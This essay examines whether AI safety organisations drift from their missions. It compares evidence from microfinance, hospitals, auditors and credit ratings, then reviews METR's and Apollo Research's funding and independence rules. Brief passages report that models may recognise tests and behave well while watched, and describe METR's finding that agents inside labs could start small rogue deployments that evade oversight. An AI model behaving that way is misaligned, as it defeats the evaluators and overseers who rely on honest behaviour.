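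Irregular and Gray Swan have been security businesses from early on, so they had less of a charitable past to leave behind. Irregular builds simulated computer networks and measures whether a model can break into them. Developers could also train models on these networks, and Irregular's row would change if it began selling them for that purpose. Gray Swan organises contests in which people try to make AI models misbehave. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, chairs the OpenAI committee that can halt a release. This is a potential conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that Gray Swan has changed its work.

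### Why the table gives no reliable rate

Nine of the eleven organisations have started a business or raised investors' money to build one. Of these nine, OpenAI and Anthropic have clearly drifted from their missions, a rate of 22%. Including the four doubtful cases raises the rate to 67%. Most of this difference comes from judgements about Elicit and Conjecture, on which reasonable people could disagree, and about two companies that are only a couple of years old.

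Even if everyone agreed on the classification, nine cases would be too few to estimate how often organisations drift from their missions. If the nine were a random sample and two had drifted, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 3% to 60%. The real uncertainty is greater because the nine are organisations that people in the field have heard of, not a random sample.

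Six of the nine had also been in business for roughly three years or less by autumn 2026, so most haven't had long to drift. OpenAI abolished its profit caps about six years after introducing them. About five years after its founding, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause. A similar table from 2022 would probably have listed Anthropic as showing no clear sign of drift.

Failed companies are also missing from the record. A start-up that runs out of money takes down its website, and few people write its history. If companies that refuse unsafe but profitable work fail more often, mission drift will look more common among the survivors than it is overall. The bias could also run in the other direction, since companies that abandon safety and then fail are missing too.

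Fame probably causes the largest distortion. In an invented example, 40 safety organisations start businesses and 10 of them drift, a rate of 25%. Capabilities work attracts more money and attention, so 8 of these 10 become well known, compared with 3 of the 30 that stay with safety. Anyone who counted only the well-known companies would find that 8 of 11 had drifted, or 73%. People could therefore remember real cases accurately and still greatly overestimate the rate.

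Comparing safety organisations that sell products with donation-funded ones such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI doesn't isolate the effect of selling products. People who choose to rely on donations may care less about growth to begin with, so their organisations might have stayed with safety even if they had sold products.

### Whether the known cases form a pattern

These difficulties lie behind an argument over Mawby and Landes's *AI Safety Needs Startups* (2026), an essay that encourages people to found safety companies. A reader commented that such companies "almost inevitably devolve into making things worse" and should have to meet a very high standard before anyone trusted them. A co-author replied that there were too few examples to establish a pattern, or to treat drift as a structural flaw that should rule such companies out. The co-author accepted that Anthropic was the strongest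 example and was clearly speeding up frontier AI development, but pointed out that it had also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

The cases don't establish a pattern, but they don't show that drift is rare either, and an upper limit of 60% should worry anyone starting a company. According to the essay, many start-ups with a strong safety thesis "will drift into pure capabilities work or adjacent markets". Mawby and Landes think this is often healthy, because customers can reveal that the original plan was poor. That is a fair defence of a company whose research was making no progress and which now sells something harmless, but it is much weaker when the new work adds to the risk the company was founded to reduce.

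The essay also claims that companies fail more visibly than non-profits, whose unsuccessful research can go unnoticed. This is true when a company goes bankrupt, but one that drifts from its mission may look successful, with rising revenue and a growing staff.

In the same reply, the author cited an estimate that capabilities work receives about 250 times as much funding as safety work. With the two so unequal, the author thought it more important to find approaches that could do a great deal of good than to avoid every approach that might do harm. Whether this is right depends on how much harm a drifting company does. Let d be the share of companies that drift. Suppose a company that stays with safety does one unit of good, and one that drifts does h units of harm:

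Expected benefit per company = (1 − d) − d × h

If d is 60%, founding safety companies does more harm than good once h exceeds about two-thirds. If d is 3%, h would have to exceed about 32. Harm on that scale is conceivable, because the harm from one company that speeds up the whole frontier could outweigh the good done by dozens of small ones that make decent monitoring software. In that case, the average harm would depend almost entirely on one or two very large companies, and we would learn little about it by counting cases.

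Mawby is building a safety company, and Landes works for BlueDot, which trains people for careers in AI safety and runs a programme for founders. Their optimism needs support from someone with less at stake. Older fields have far more organisations, and researchers have compared organisations in those fields before and after they became commercial.

### Microfinance lenders

Microfinance began in the 1970s as charitable lending of small sums to people whom banks turned away. Many lenders later took on commercial investors, and critics expected them to move towards better-off borrowers, because a large loan costs little more to administer than a small one. The critics' worries grew when the Mexican lender Compartamos sold shares to the public and made a few people about $450 million.

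Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, tested whether microfinance lenders move away from poor borrowers, using data on 379 lenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008. Their main measure was average loan size, adjusted for price differences between countries, since the poorest people usually borrow least. They also looked at lending to women, rural areas and groups of borrowers who vouch for one another.

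They found no sign of drift in the industry as a whole. The average loan was slightly smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although incomes per person in developing countries almost doubled between 1998 and 2008. Group and rural lending became more common. The share of lenders that deliberately favoured women fell, the only measure to move the wrong way.

The study also explains how the pressure works. Leaving out deposits and risk, its model of a lender comes down to this:

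Average loan = (profit per client + cost per client) ÷ margin on each dollar lent

A lender that earns a margin of 20 cents per dollar, spends $60 a year on each client and wants a profit of $20 per client needs an average loan of $400. If its owners demand $40 of profit per client, the average loan has to rise to $500, which excludes some poorer people. But if the lender also cuts its costs to $40 per client, it can make that $40 profit with an average loan of $400.

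The data fitted this account. Lenders with higher profits per client made larger loans, as critics had feared, but so did lenders with higher costs, and the effect of costs was about one and a half times as large. Profit therefore did put pressure on lenders to serve richer clients, but growing efficiency seems to have offset it.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what happens when a charity becomes a company. Mersland and Strøm studied lenders of every legal form, mostly for about four years each, and called for research on those that had converted. Their sample also left out lenders that had never sought a rating, and lenders seek ratings mainly to attract outside money.

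*From NGOs to banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2016) studied 66 non-profit lenders that became companies with shareholders, using each lender's earlier record to predict how it would have developed without converting. Average loan size rose sharply after conversion, and the paper said that mission drift "cannot be ruled out". It also described three earlier comparisons of converted and unconverted lenders. All three found larger loans after conversion, and at least two found that women made up a smaller share of clients.

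Borrowers also gained, because the interest that lenders earned on their loans fell by 5.9 percentage points. D'Espallier and colleagues attributed 3.9 points of that fall to the conversion itself. Return on equity, the profit on each dollar the owners have invested, was lower than predicted for about five years and then 16 to 32 percentage points higher. A study covering only the first three years would therefore have found little benefit to investors.

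A lender's average loan can grow without the lender dropping its poor clients. Suppose it has 1,000 clients with loans of $200 and adds 500 with loans of $800. The average doubles to $400, although every poor client is still there. The converted lenders made larger loans but also reached more customers, so some of them may have grown in this way. Similarly, the share of an AI company's staff who work on safety can fall because the company moved researchers to a product, or because it hired product engineers and kept all its researchers.

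### Hospitals

Hospitals allow a more direct test, because researchers can check whether patients are more likely to die after a change of ownership. *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002) found that patients were more likely to die after a hospital became for-profit. The study covered 73,503 admissions of older Americans to 3,645 hospitals between 1984 and 1995. Of these hospitals, 133 had changed from public or non-profit to for-profit ownership.

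One to two years after such a change, a patient's chance of dying within a year of admission was about 9 percentage points higher than it had been at the same hospital five or more years before the change. The hospitals cut staff and wages, and their profit margins rose. Hospitals that changed in the opposite direction had no such increase in deaths, which suggests that the disruption of changing owners wasn't the cause.

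Picone and colleagues had predicted this from what patients can and can't see. A hospital gains little by spending less on pleasant rooms, because patients notice the difference. It can spend less on tests or on planning for a patient's return home, and few people will connect a death months later with those cuts. An AI safety company could likewise improve its dashboard and neglect the failures that customers don't notice.

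But the estimate is imprecise, because only 2,592 of the admissions were to hospitals that became for-profit. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 2 to 17 points. In the main analysis, the increases in deaths within a month and within six months could have been due to chance. After three years, the one-year death rate had returned to its old level, possibly because managers saw the results and reversed some of the cuts. In an alternative analysis comparing hospitals within the same area, the increase shrank to about 5 points.

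Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha reached a more reassuring conclusion in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2014. They compared death rates, quality of care and patient mix at 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 and at 631 similar hospitals that didn't. The converted hospitals improved their finances. Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014) reports that conversion did not appear to lower the quality of care or the proportion of poor or minority patients, and Jha called the focus on legal status "a distraction".

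The two studies may have reached different results because they cover different periods. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* notes that the conversions linked to higher mortality mostly took place in the 1990s, before public monitoring of hospital quality. If monitoring made the difference, owners can seek profit without neglecting patients as long as outsiders measure how patients fare. But different kinds of hospitals may also have converted in the two periods, and neither study can separate these explanations.

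A more recent study gives more reason to think ownership matters. In *The Impact of Privatization*, Duggan, Gupta and colleagues (2023) estimated that 258 transfers of public hospitals to private owners led to about 920 additional deaths a year. Not all private owners seek a profit, so this isn't direct evidence about for-profit conversion. According to The Nation's Health, the hospitals admitted 15% fewer patients on Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people on low incomes, after the transfers. Medicaid is known for paying hospitals little. The number of patients on Medicare, the programme for older people, did not change significantly.

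### What carries over to AI

| Field | Who pays | Who is meant to benefit | What outsiders can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfinance | Borrowers | Poor borrowers | Loan size, interest rates, share of women |
| Hospitals | Mostly insurers and governments | Patients | Death rates and quality of care |
| AI safety | AI developers and businesses that use AI | The public, including future generations | No agreed measure of reduced catastrophic risk |

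Microfinance lenders that converted made larger loans, even though microfinance should be the easiest of these fields for combining a mission with a business. The people who pay are usually the people the lender wants to help, and a borrower who gets a bad deal can sometimes go elsewhere, so a lender that wants to keep its clients has a reason to treat them well. But the converted lenders could also improve their results by choosing different customers, much as a safety company can turn from frontier developers to ordinary businesses.

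Hospital patients are in a weaker position because someone else usually pays for their treatment and they can't easily judge its quality. The Medicaid patients in Duggan's study needed the hospitals as much as other patients did, but brought in less money.

In AI safety, the customers and beneficiaries only partly overlap. A company that buys a monitor for its coding agents is protecting itself, but if a scheming model caused a catastrophe, most of the victims would never have bought anything from the supplier. They can't take their business elsewhere or ask for a better product. In this respect, evidence from the older fields probably understates the pressure on AI safety companies to abandon their mission.

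The microfinance evidence on costs is more encouraging for AI safety companies. If cheaper computing or automated research lets a safety company do the same work for less, it can satisfy its investors without switching to different customers. This helps only if the company wants to keep doing the work and its investors don't raise their demands.

Mission drift may also do more harm in AI safety than in microfinance. A lender that moves to richer clients mostly does less good than before, whereas a safety organisation that moves into capabilities work may increase the danger from AI. A rate of drift that donors could tolerate in microfinance might therefore be unacceptable in AI.

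When the lenders became companies, banking authorities also usually began to regulate them, and in Bangladesh the rules capped the interest they could charge. The hospitals in the *JAMA* study already had their quality publicly reported. An AI safety organisation that becomes a company takes on shareholders, but no regulator begins checking whether its products reduce the risks it was founded to address.

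## How payment influences auditors

Public monitoring may be one reason the later hospital conversions seem to have done less harm. But monitoring helps only if the people who do it report what they find. Auditors have a reason not to, because the company they audit usually chooses them and pays their fee.

A company pays for an audit so that investors, lenders or regulators will trust its figures, and they will trust them only if they think the auditor would have reported a problem. A product developer, by contrast, mainly has to satisfy the people who buy and use the product. An AI developer that buys a monitor has some reason to want one that works, but it may prefer an auditor who overlooks problems.

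### The cost of an honest report

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the chance that the auditor will both discover a problem and report it:

Audit quality = chance of discovering a problem × chance of reporting it once discovered

An auditor who finds 90% of problems but reports only half of those reveals 45% of all problems. Auditors need skill and effort to find problems, and independence from the client to report them.

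DeAngelo argued that auditors are tempted to be lenient because keeping a client is profitable. A new auditor has to spend time learning the client's business, and a client that changed auditors would have to pay for that again. The current auditor can therefore charge more for later audits than they cost to carry out. But if outsiders discover that it has been lenient, the auditor may lose its other clients too, because nobody will trust accounts that it has approved. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones, since they have more to lose if they are caught and depend less on any one client.

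In a hypothetical example, a client brings an auditor $0.5 million a year in profit and would normally stay another five years, so it is worth $2.5 million. An adverse report has a 40% chance of losing the client, so its expected cost is $1 million. A lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor $10 million in lost business, so its expected cost is half as much, $0.5 million.

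If the auditor also earns $3 million a year selling software to the client, an angry client could take away $3.5 million a year for five years, or $17.5 million, and 40% of that is $7 million.

| Situation | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Audit only | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Audit and software | $7 million | $0.5 million |
| Audit only, and the client can't dismiss the auditor | $0 | $0.5 million |
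| Audit and software, and the client can cancel only the software | $6 million | $0.5 million |

Among these situations, honesty is profitable only when the auditor sells nothing else and the client can't dismiss it. Protecting an auditor from dismissal does little good if the client also buys its software and can punish it by cancelling.

Outsiders could also make honesty more profitable than leniency by catching lenient auditors more often. The chance of exposure would have to exceed 10% for an auditor that sells only audits and 70% for one that also sells the software. A 70% chance is hard to imagine in a field where problems may stay hidden for years. As DeAngelo expected, a larger firm has a stronger reason to be honest. With $40 million to lose, it would expect leniency to cost it $2 million, which is enough to make it report honestly if it sold only audits, but not if it also sold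 the software.

The example assumes that auditors care only about money and can estimate these chances. Many auditors also value their professional reputation or want to tell the truth. To find out how much payment matters in practice, researchers have to compare auditors' reports with the actual condition of what they audited.

### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Researchers have studied how payment influences auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to send the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, an audit each year. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to sample its waste water and chimney gases.

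The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions for the new rules. The others continued to hire their own auditors.

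Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept the assignment. They paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. In the second year, the researchers tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched these repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

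Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for soot and dust that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat checks that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors found a pollutant within the limit than repeat checks did | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

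Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but the repeat checks found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Auditors seem to have invented readings just below the limit because these made a plant look legal without attracting attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported a suspiciously large number of readings just under the limit.

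Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant met the limit at plants the researchers had assigned to them. They reported more truthfully when their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system, mainly because of cleaner waste water. The proportion of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. These plants risked the most from an accurate report, because when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator usually threatened to close it or had its electricity or water cut off. The regulator seldom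 did this to plants only slightly over the limit.

The size of the reduction in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports, because part of the reduction comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They tentatively estimated that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

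The trial tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment, central payment, repeat checks or bonuses each contributed. Two results hint that the bonuses and the checks each had an effect. The pollution levels auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too.

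Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to combine the reforms. If plants could still have chosen their auditors, lenient auditors would have attracted more work even with a fixed fee. Repeat checks alone would have left auditors with the same reason to be lenient. Auditors assigned at random but paid too little would still have had a reason to skip the measurements.

According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers later promoted their findings within Indian government agencies and to the US Environmental Protection Agency. But the trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that auditors and the people who check them might eventually collude.

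AI evaluations would also be harder to check than chimney emissions, which a second team can sample and compare with a legal limit. A second AI evaluator could repeat a test and expose a false score, but if the model recognised the test and behaved well both times, both evaluators would reach the same wrong answer. Gujarat's reforms are therefore a better remedy for dishonest reporting than for tests that don't measure the danger.

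### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when its client Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. A U.S. Senate subcommittee found that Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, including about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen also did some of Enron's internal auditing, and Enron called the combination "an integrated audit".

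Under this arrangement, Andersen sometimes audited its own advice. Enron had set up a series of deals, called the Raptors, that were supposed to protect it from losses on its investments. Real protection passes the risk to someone else, but the Raptors relied mostly on Enron's own shares, so they were likely to fail if the share price fell. Enron used them to hide almost $1 billion of losses in a year. Andersen earned about $1.3 million for work on the Raptors, and then audited the accounts in which they appeared.

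Andersen's staff expressed many concerns to each other about Enron's accounting, but Enron's directors said that nobody had passed these on to them. In March 2001, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from overseeing the Enron audit at Enron's request. The subcommittee asked Robert Jaedicke, who had chaired Enron's audit committee for more than ten years, whether he had ever known auditors to admit that they were too close to management. He replied that they "would not last very long if they did that".

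It is harder to show that the consulting fees caused Andersen's failure. Rick Antle, a Yale accounting professor, told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that auditors who refuse a client too often lose the client, while those who agree to everything could end up in jail. He added that nobody yet had enough information to say whether the fees had influenced Andersen. The Senate investigation later uncovered much more about Andersen's relationship with Enron, but Andersen would have wanted to keep its $25 million audit fee even without the consulting work.

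By DeAngelo's account, Andersen's size should have protected its independence. Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and the firm lost nearly all its business after the scandal. One possible explanation is that the partners who worked on Enron depended on it far more than the firm did. A partner whose career depends on one large client may take a risk that would be foolish for the firm. Another is that Andersen's staff thought they were very unlikely to be caught. In either case, an audit firm's total income is a poor guide to the pressure on the people who write its reports.

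### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

The SEC, which regulates American stock markets, had warned before Enron collapsed that accounting firms had formed an "increasingly complex web of business and financial relationships" with the companies they audited. Congress took this up in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers companies whose shares trade publicly. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107-204* (2002), as the act is formally known, set these limits:

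- An audit firm can't sell a client bookkeeping, financial software design, valuations, internal auditing, management services, investment banking or legal services while auditing it.
- The client's audit committee, a group of its directors, has to approve other services in advance, including tax advice, with an exception for small amounts.
- The lead partner and the reviewing partner have to leave the audit after five years.
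- A firm can't audit a company if one of the company's top executives worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year.
- The audit committee, not the managers, appoints, pays and oversees the auditor. Its members can't accept consulting fees from the company.

In the invented example, the ban on other services would reduce what the auditor could lose by being honest from $7 million to $1 million. Leniency would still be cheaper, because the client could dismiss the auditor. Dismissal should be less likely if independent directors make that decision instead of managers, but directors also dislike bad news about their company.

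Congress also created a board to oversee audit firms. Public companies fund it through a compulsory fee based on their market value, so an audit firm can't threaten to withhold the board's income. The fines the board collects go towards scholarships for accounting students, so it can't increase its budget by punishing more firms. The fee pays only for oversight, unlike Gujarat's central fund, which paid the auditors themselves.

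Three former SEC chairmen wanted Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress only asked for a study of the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Governments had often restricted what else auditors could sell, but had not removed this most basic conflict of interest.

### Whether consulting fees make audits worse

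Research on consulting fees has produced mixed results. In 2002, Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found that American companies that paid their auditors more for other services showed more signs of manipulating their earnings. Later researchers found that this result depended on how they measured the fees and the manipulation. Also in 2002, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied companies in financial trouble and found no link between consulting fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a company might not survive.

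These studies compare companies that chose to buy different amounts of consulting. A company that is growing quickly or buying other businesses may need more advice and have accounts that are harder to judge, which could make consulting look more harmful than it is. Consulting may also help auditors find mistakes by teaching them about the company. The case for banning it therefore relies partly on the incentives it creates and on investors being unable to see whether an auditor has resisted them.

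The Gujarat trial is stronger evidence because the researchers decided at random which plants could choose their auditors. But it didn't test consulting, so it supports changing who hires and pays auditors more directly than it supports banning them from selling other services.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies face a similar conflict. They estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers seemed to have more business at stake.

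In another study, John Griffin and Dragon Tang examined one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt, of the kind involved in the 2008 financial crisis. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted which ratings the agency would later have to lower. At least one department therefore had the knowledge to rate the debt more accurately.

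In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required borrowers to pay them upfront. This made it harder for a borrower to see several opinions and pay only for the most flattering one. Apollo's promise never to accept payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome guards against a similar problem. But an agency that is paid upfront may still want the borrower's next contract.

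### Bias that auditors don't notice

Enron's auditors and Gujarat's pollution auditors often knew that something was wrong. Don Moore, Max Bazerman and their colleagues studied what happens when auditors believe they are being fair. In one experiment, they gave students the same information about a fictional company for sale and asked them to estimate its value, some as the seller's auditor and others as the buyer's. The seller's auditors gave higher estimates, and they still did so when the researchers then asked for private estimates and offered to reward accuracy.

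The students had no reason to lie in their private estimates, so they had probably come to believe what suited their side. The researchers also gave professional auditors ambiguous accounting problems. They were more likely to approve a company's accounts when they imagined the company had hired them than when they imagined working for an outside investor.

Experiments like these leave out much of what auditors face in practice, such as colleagues who review their findings and the risk of a lawsuit. Those checks might weaken the influence of payment, but it might also be stronger than in the experiments because a real auditor may work with the same client for years. Penalties for lying won't do much to correct a bias that auditors haven't noticed. Such a bias can easily affect judgements about AI risk, because there are few agreed standards and the evidence is often ambiguous.

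Bazerman and his colleagues concluded that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial. Duflo and colleagues saw their trial in Gujarat as a test of whether such ties could survive a change in incentives. The ties largely didn't survive, as the same firms reported much more truthfully under the new incentives. However, an auditor who has been inventing readings can decide to stop, while one who sincerely misjudges ambiguous evidence may not know there is anything to correct.

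Preventing close ties from forming, for example by replacing auditors regularly, may help more. Each new auditor has to learn the client's business, which was fairly easy in Gujarat because an audit took about three days a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where this learning takes more work, as in financial auditing, it may be better to assign an auditor for longer than a year. The auditor would understand the client better, but would also have more time to adopt the client's point of view.

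## How METR and Apollo Research handle money and access

Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully once factories no longer chose and paid them. AI has no central fund that assigns evaluators to developers, so METR and Apollo Research have set their own rules about money. METR assesses developers' risks for free and relies mainly on donations. Apollo charges developers but limits the kinds of payment it will accept.

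### METR's rules on donations

METR grew out of ARC Evals, a team at a research non-profit whose head, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), Beth Barnes led the team after working at OpenAI and DeepMind. She still runs METR, which became independent in 2023. It aims to publish evidence about what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work.

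People who can do this work are expensive. In *FYI*, a fundraising post, Barnes explained that developers' arguments for the safety of their models increasingly depend on details of training. METR therefore has to hire researchers who could otherwise work for the developers, at a time when AI companies' pay is rising steeply. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that donors had committed about $71 million in six months.

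Barnes also wrote in her post that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". It was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, provided the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The post probably dates from 2025, because a commenter congratulated METR on winning a grant "last year", and METR had announced that grant in October 2024.

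METR has since tightened this rule. It says on its donations page, *Why donate?*, that it cannot accept donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. Including donations made at their direction matters because wealthy people often give through a fund that legally belongs to someone else. METR does not explain the change there, but the old rule would have become much riskier as developers' shares rose in value. It would have let METR get almost half its income from people whose wealth rose and fell with the value of a company it was assessing.

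The new wording leaves some cases open. Former employees may keep their shares for years after leaving a developer, and pooled donation funds may include money from current employees. METR receives money from such funds, including Longview Philanthropy's. It publishes a full conflict of interest policy and principles for working with AI companies. It promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose any that remain in the assessments they affect. Disclosure lets readers decide how far to discount a finding but does not reduce any bias in it.

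### Why Apollo charges

Apollo Research said in November 2025 that it wanted evaluation to become a thriving field modelled on larger, established industries, and that evaluators should be paid fairly. It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. Apollo said this was its practice until the field reaches "an ideal state where other mechanisms may be promising", so it apparently does not think developers should always pay their own evaluators.

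There is a good case for charging AI companies for tests. If donors pay for tests of a rich company's models, they have less to spend on research that no company will buy. Epoch AI, also a non-profit, says in *Funders* that it charges at least as much as industry consultants to avoid accidentally subsidising its partners. Fee income can also grow with the number of models that need testing, while donations may not. The Gujarat trial gives another reason to charge, since auditors there often skipped the measurements when their fees did not cover a proper audit.

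A market rate is difficult to establish, however, when only a few developers buy evaluations and only a few organisations can carry them out. Apollo therefore also has rules about what else it may accept:

- It refuses work in which its pay depends on the result.
- It takes no miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation.
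- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

Apollo's ban on grants and investments from developers also covers those it only expects to evaluate. A developer therefore cannot donate to Apollo a few months before their first contract, and Anthropic could not buy a stake in Apollo, as it did in Goodfire, while Apollo planned to test Anthropic's models.

None of these rules addresses an evaluator's most common temptation, which is to please clients so that they return. METR avoids that problem by refusing payment, but it accepts free tokens from developers and uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Free tokens from a developer under evaluation resemble the miscellaneous grants that Apollo refuses, although Apollo has not said whether it counts free use of a model as a grant.

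| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from developers for evaluations | Refuses it | Generally asks for the market rate |
| Other money from developers | Has accepted none | Refuses grants and investments from those it evaluates |
| Free use of models | Accepts it, including for its own research | No published rule |
| Donations from developers' employees | Refuses them | No published rule |
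| Staff with a financial interest in a developer | Promises to reduce conflicts or disclose them | Removes them from that evaluation |
| Software sold to developers | Sells none | No published rule |

### If Apollo sold Watcher to a developer it evaluates

Apollo published its rules two months before it became a company with a product team. It has not named any frontier developer as a customer for Watcher, its monitor for coding agents, but these developers are plausible buyers because they run many coding agents.

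A developer that bought both evaluations and Watcher from Apollo could punish an unwelcome report by cancelling two contracts instead of one. It would not need to threaten anyone, because Apollo's managers would know how much of the organisation's income came from that developer.

Apollo might also have to judge its own product. To assess whether a developer could stop a scheming model, an evaluator has to examine the developer's monitoring. If that monitoring includes Watcher, a critical report would embarrass Apollo's product team and might put off other customers. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict when it audited accounts that included deals it had advised on.

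The bias could run the other way if the developer had not yet bought Watcher, because an alarming report about the developer's agents would help Apollo's sales. Readers could not easily tell whether the wish to make a sale or to keep a client had influenced a particular report.

Apollo's published rules do not cover any of this. A software subscription is neither a grant nor an investment, and its price need not depend on an evaluation. The recusal rule applies to people with a financial interest in the developer, not to Apollo employees who own Apollo shares, although they would have an interest in keeping the developer as a customer. If the rule did apply to them and most staff owned shares, there might be nobody left to take over the evaluation. The ban on misrepresentation would rule out a deliberately false report but not a sincere one that was slightly too generous.

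Apollo said it was sharing only some details of its internal policy, so it may have an unpublished rule about product sales, but outsiders couldn't check whether Apollo follows it. A group of evaluators proposed a clearer standard in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They argued that evaluators who work inside a developer should have no other significant commercial business with it. A small Watcher contract might meet that standard, depending on what "significant" means, but a company-wide one would not.

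### What developers control without paying

METR took no payment for its first tests of frontier models, in 2023, but it still had very little independence. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it denied having audited GPT-4 or Claude. It explained that it had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its results would affect a release. OpenAI did not let the team fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further) to bring out abilities that ordinary use might miss. The team also had no access to the final version, which was better at some of the relevant tasks.

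METR had much better terms by early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR studied whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security measures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

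The companies had no right to approve the report, whereas earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response. But METR also listed several concessions:

- Any company could withdraw silently until it had approved some of its non-public information for publication.
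- Companies could remove or anonymise their non-public information, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the change highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.
- It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

METR said that it relies on strong working relationships with developers, and that this influenced the study's design and smaller judgements. It stands by its claims and conclusions.

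The right to withdraw silently may be the most serious of these concessions. METR wrote a private report for each company before the company approved anything for publication, so a company could have learned what METR thought of it and then left. Borrowers used to do something similar when they collected several credit ratings and paid only for the most flattering. The published report names four companies, but readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left. Even if no company withdrew, the option could have affected METR's behaviour, because METR knew it might lose a participant if it pressed too hard.

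The omitted claims are harder to judge. METR would have been wrong to publish accusations it couldn't defend, but an evaluator might apply this standard more strictly to criticism than to praise. Suppose it has five weak claims in a company's favour and five against. If it publishes all the favourable claims but only two of the unfavourable ones, readers won't see that the evidence was evenly balanced. METR did not say that it had kept weak favourable claims, but it did say that relationships had influenced what it left out, so readers have some reason to suspect bias.

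METR also appears willing to publish findings that developers dislike. The possibility of rogue deployments was unwelcome news for the four companies. In the same month, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of its models automating AI research and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report. METR has also reported new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents.

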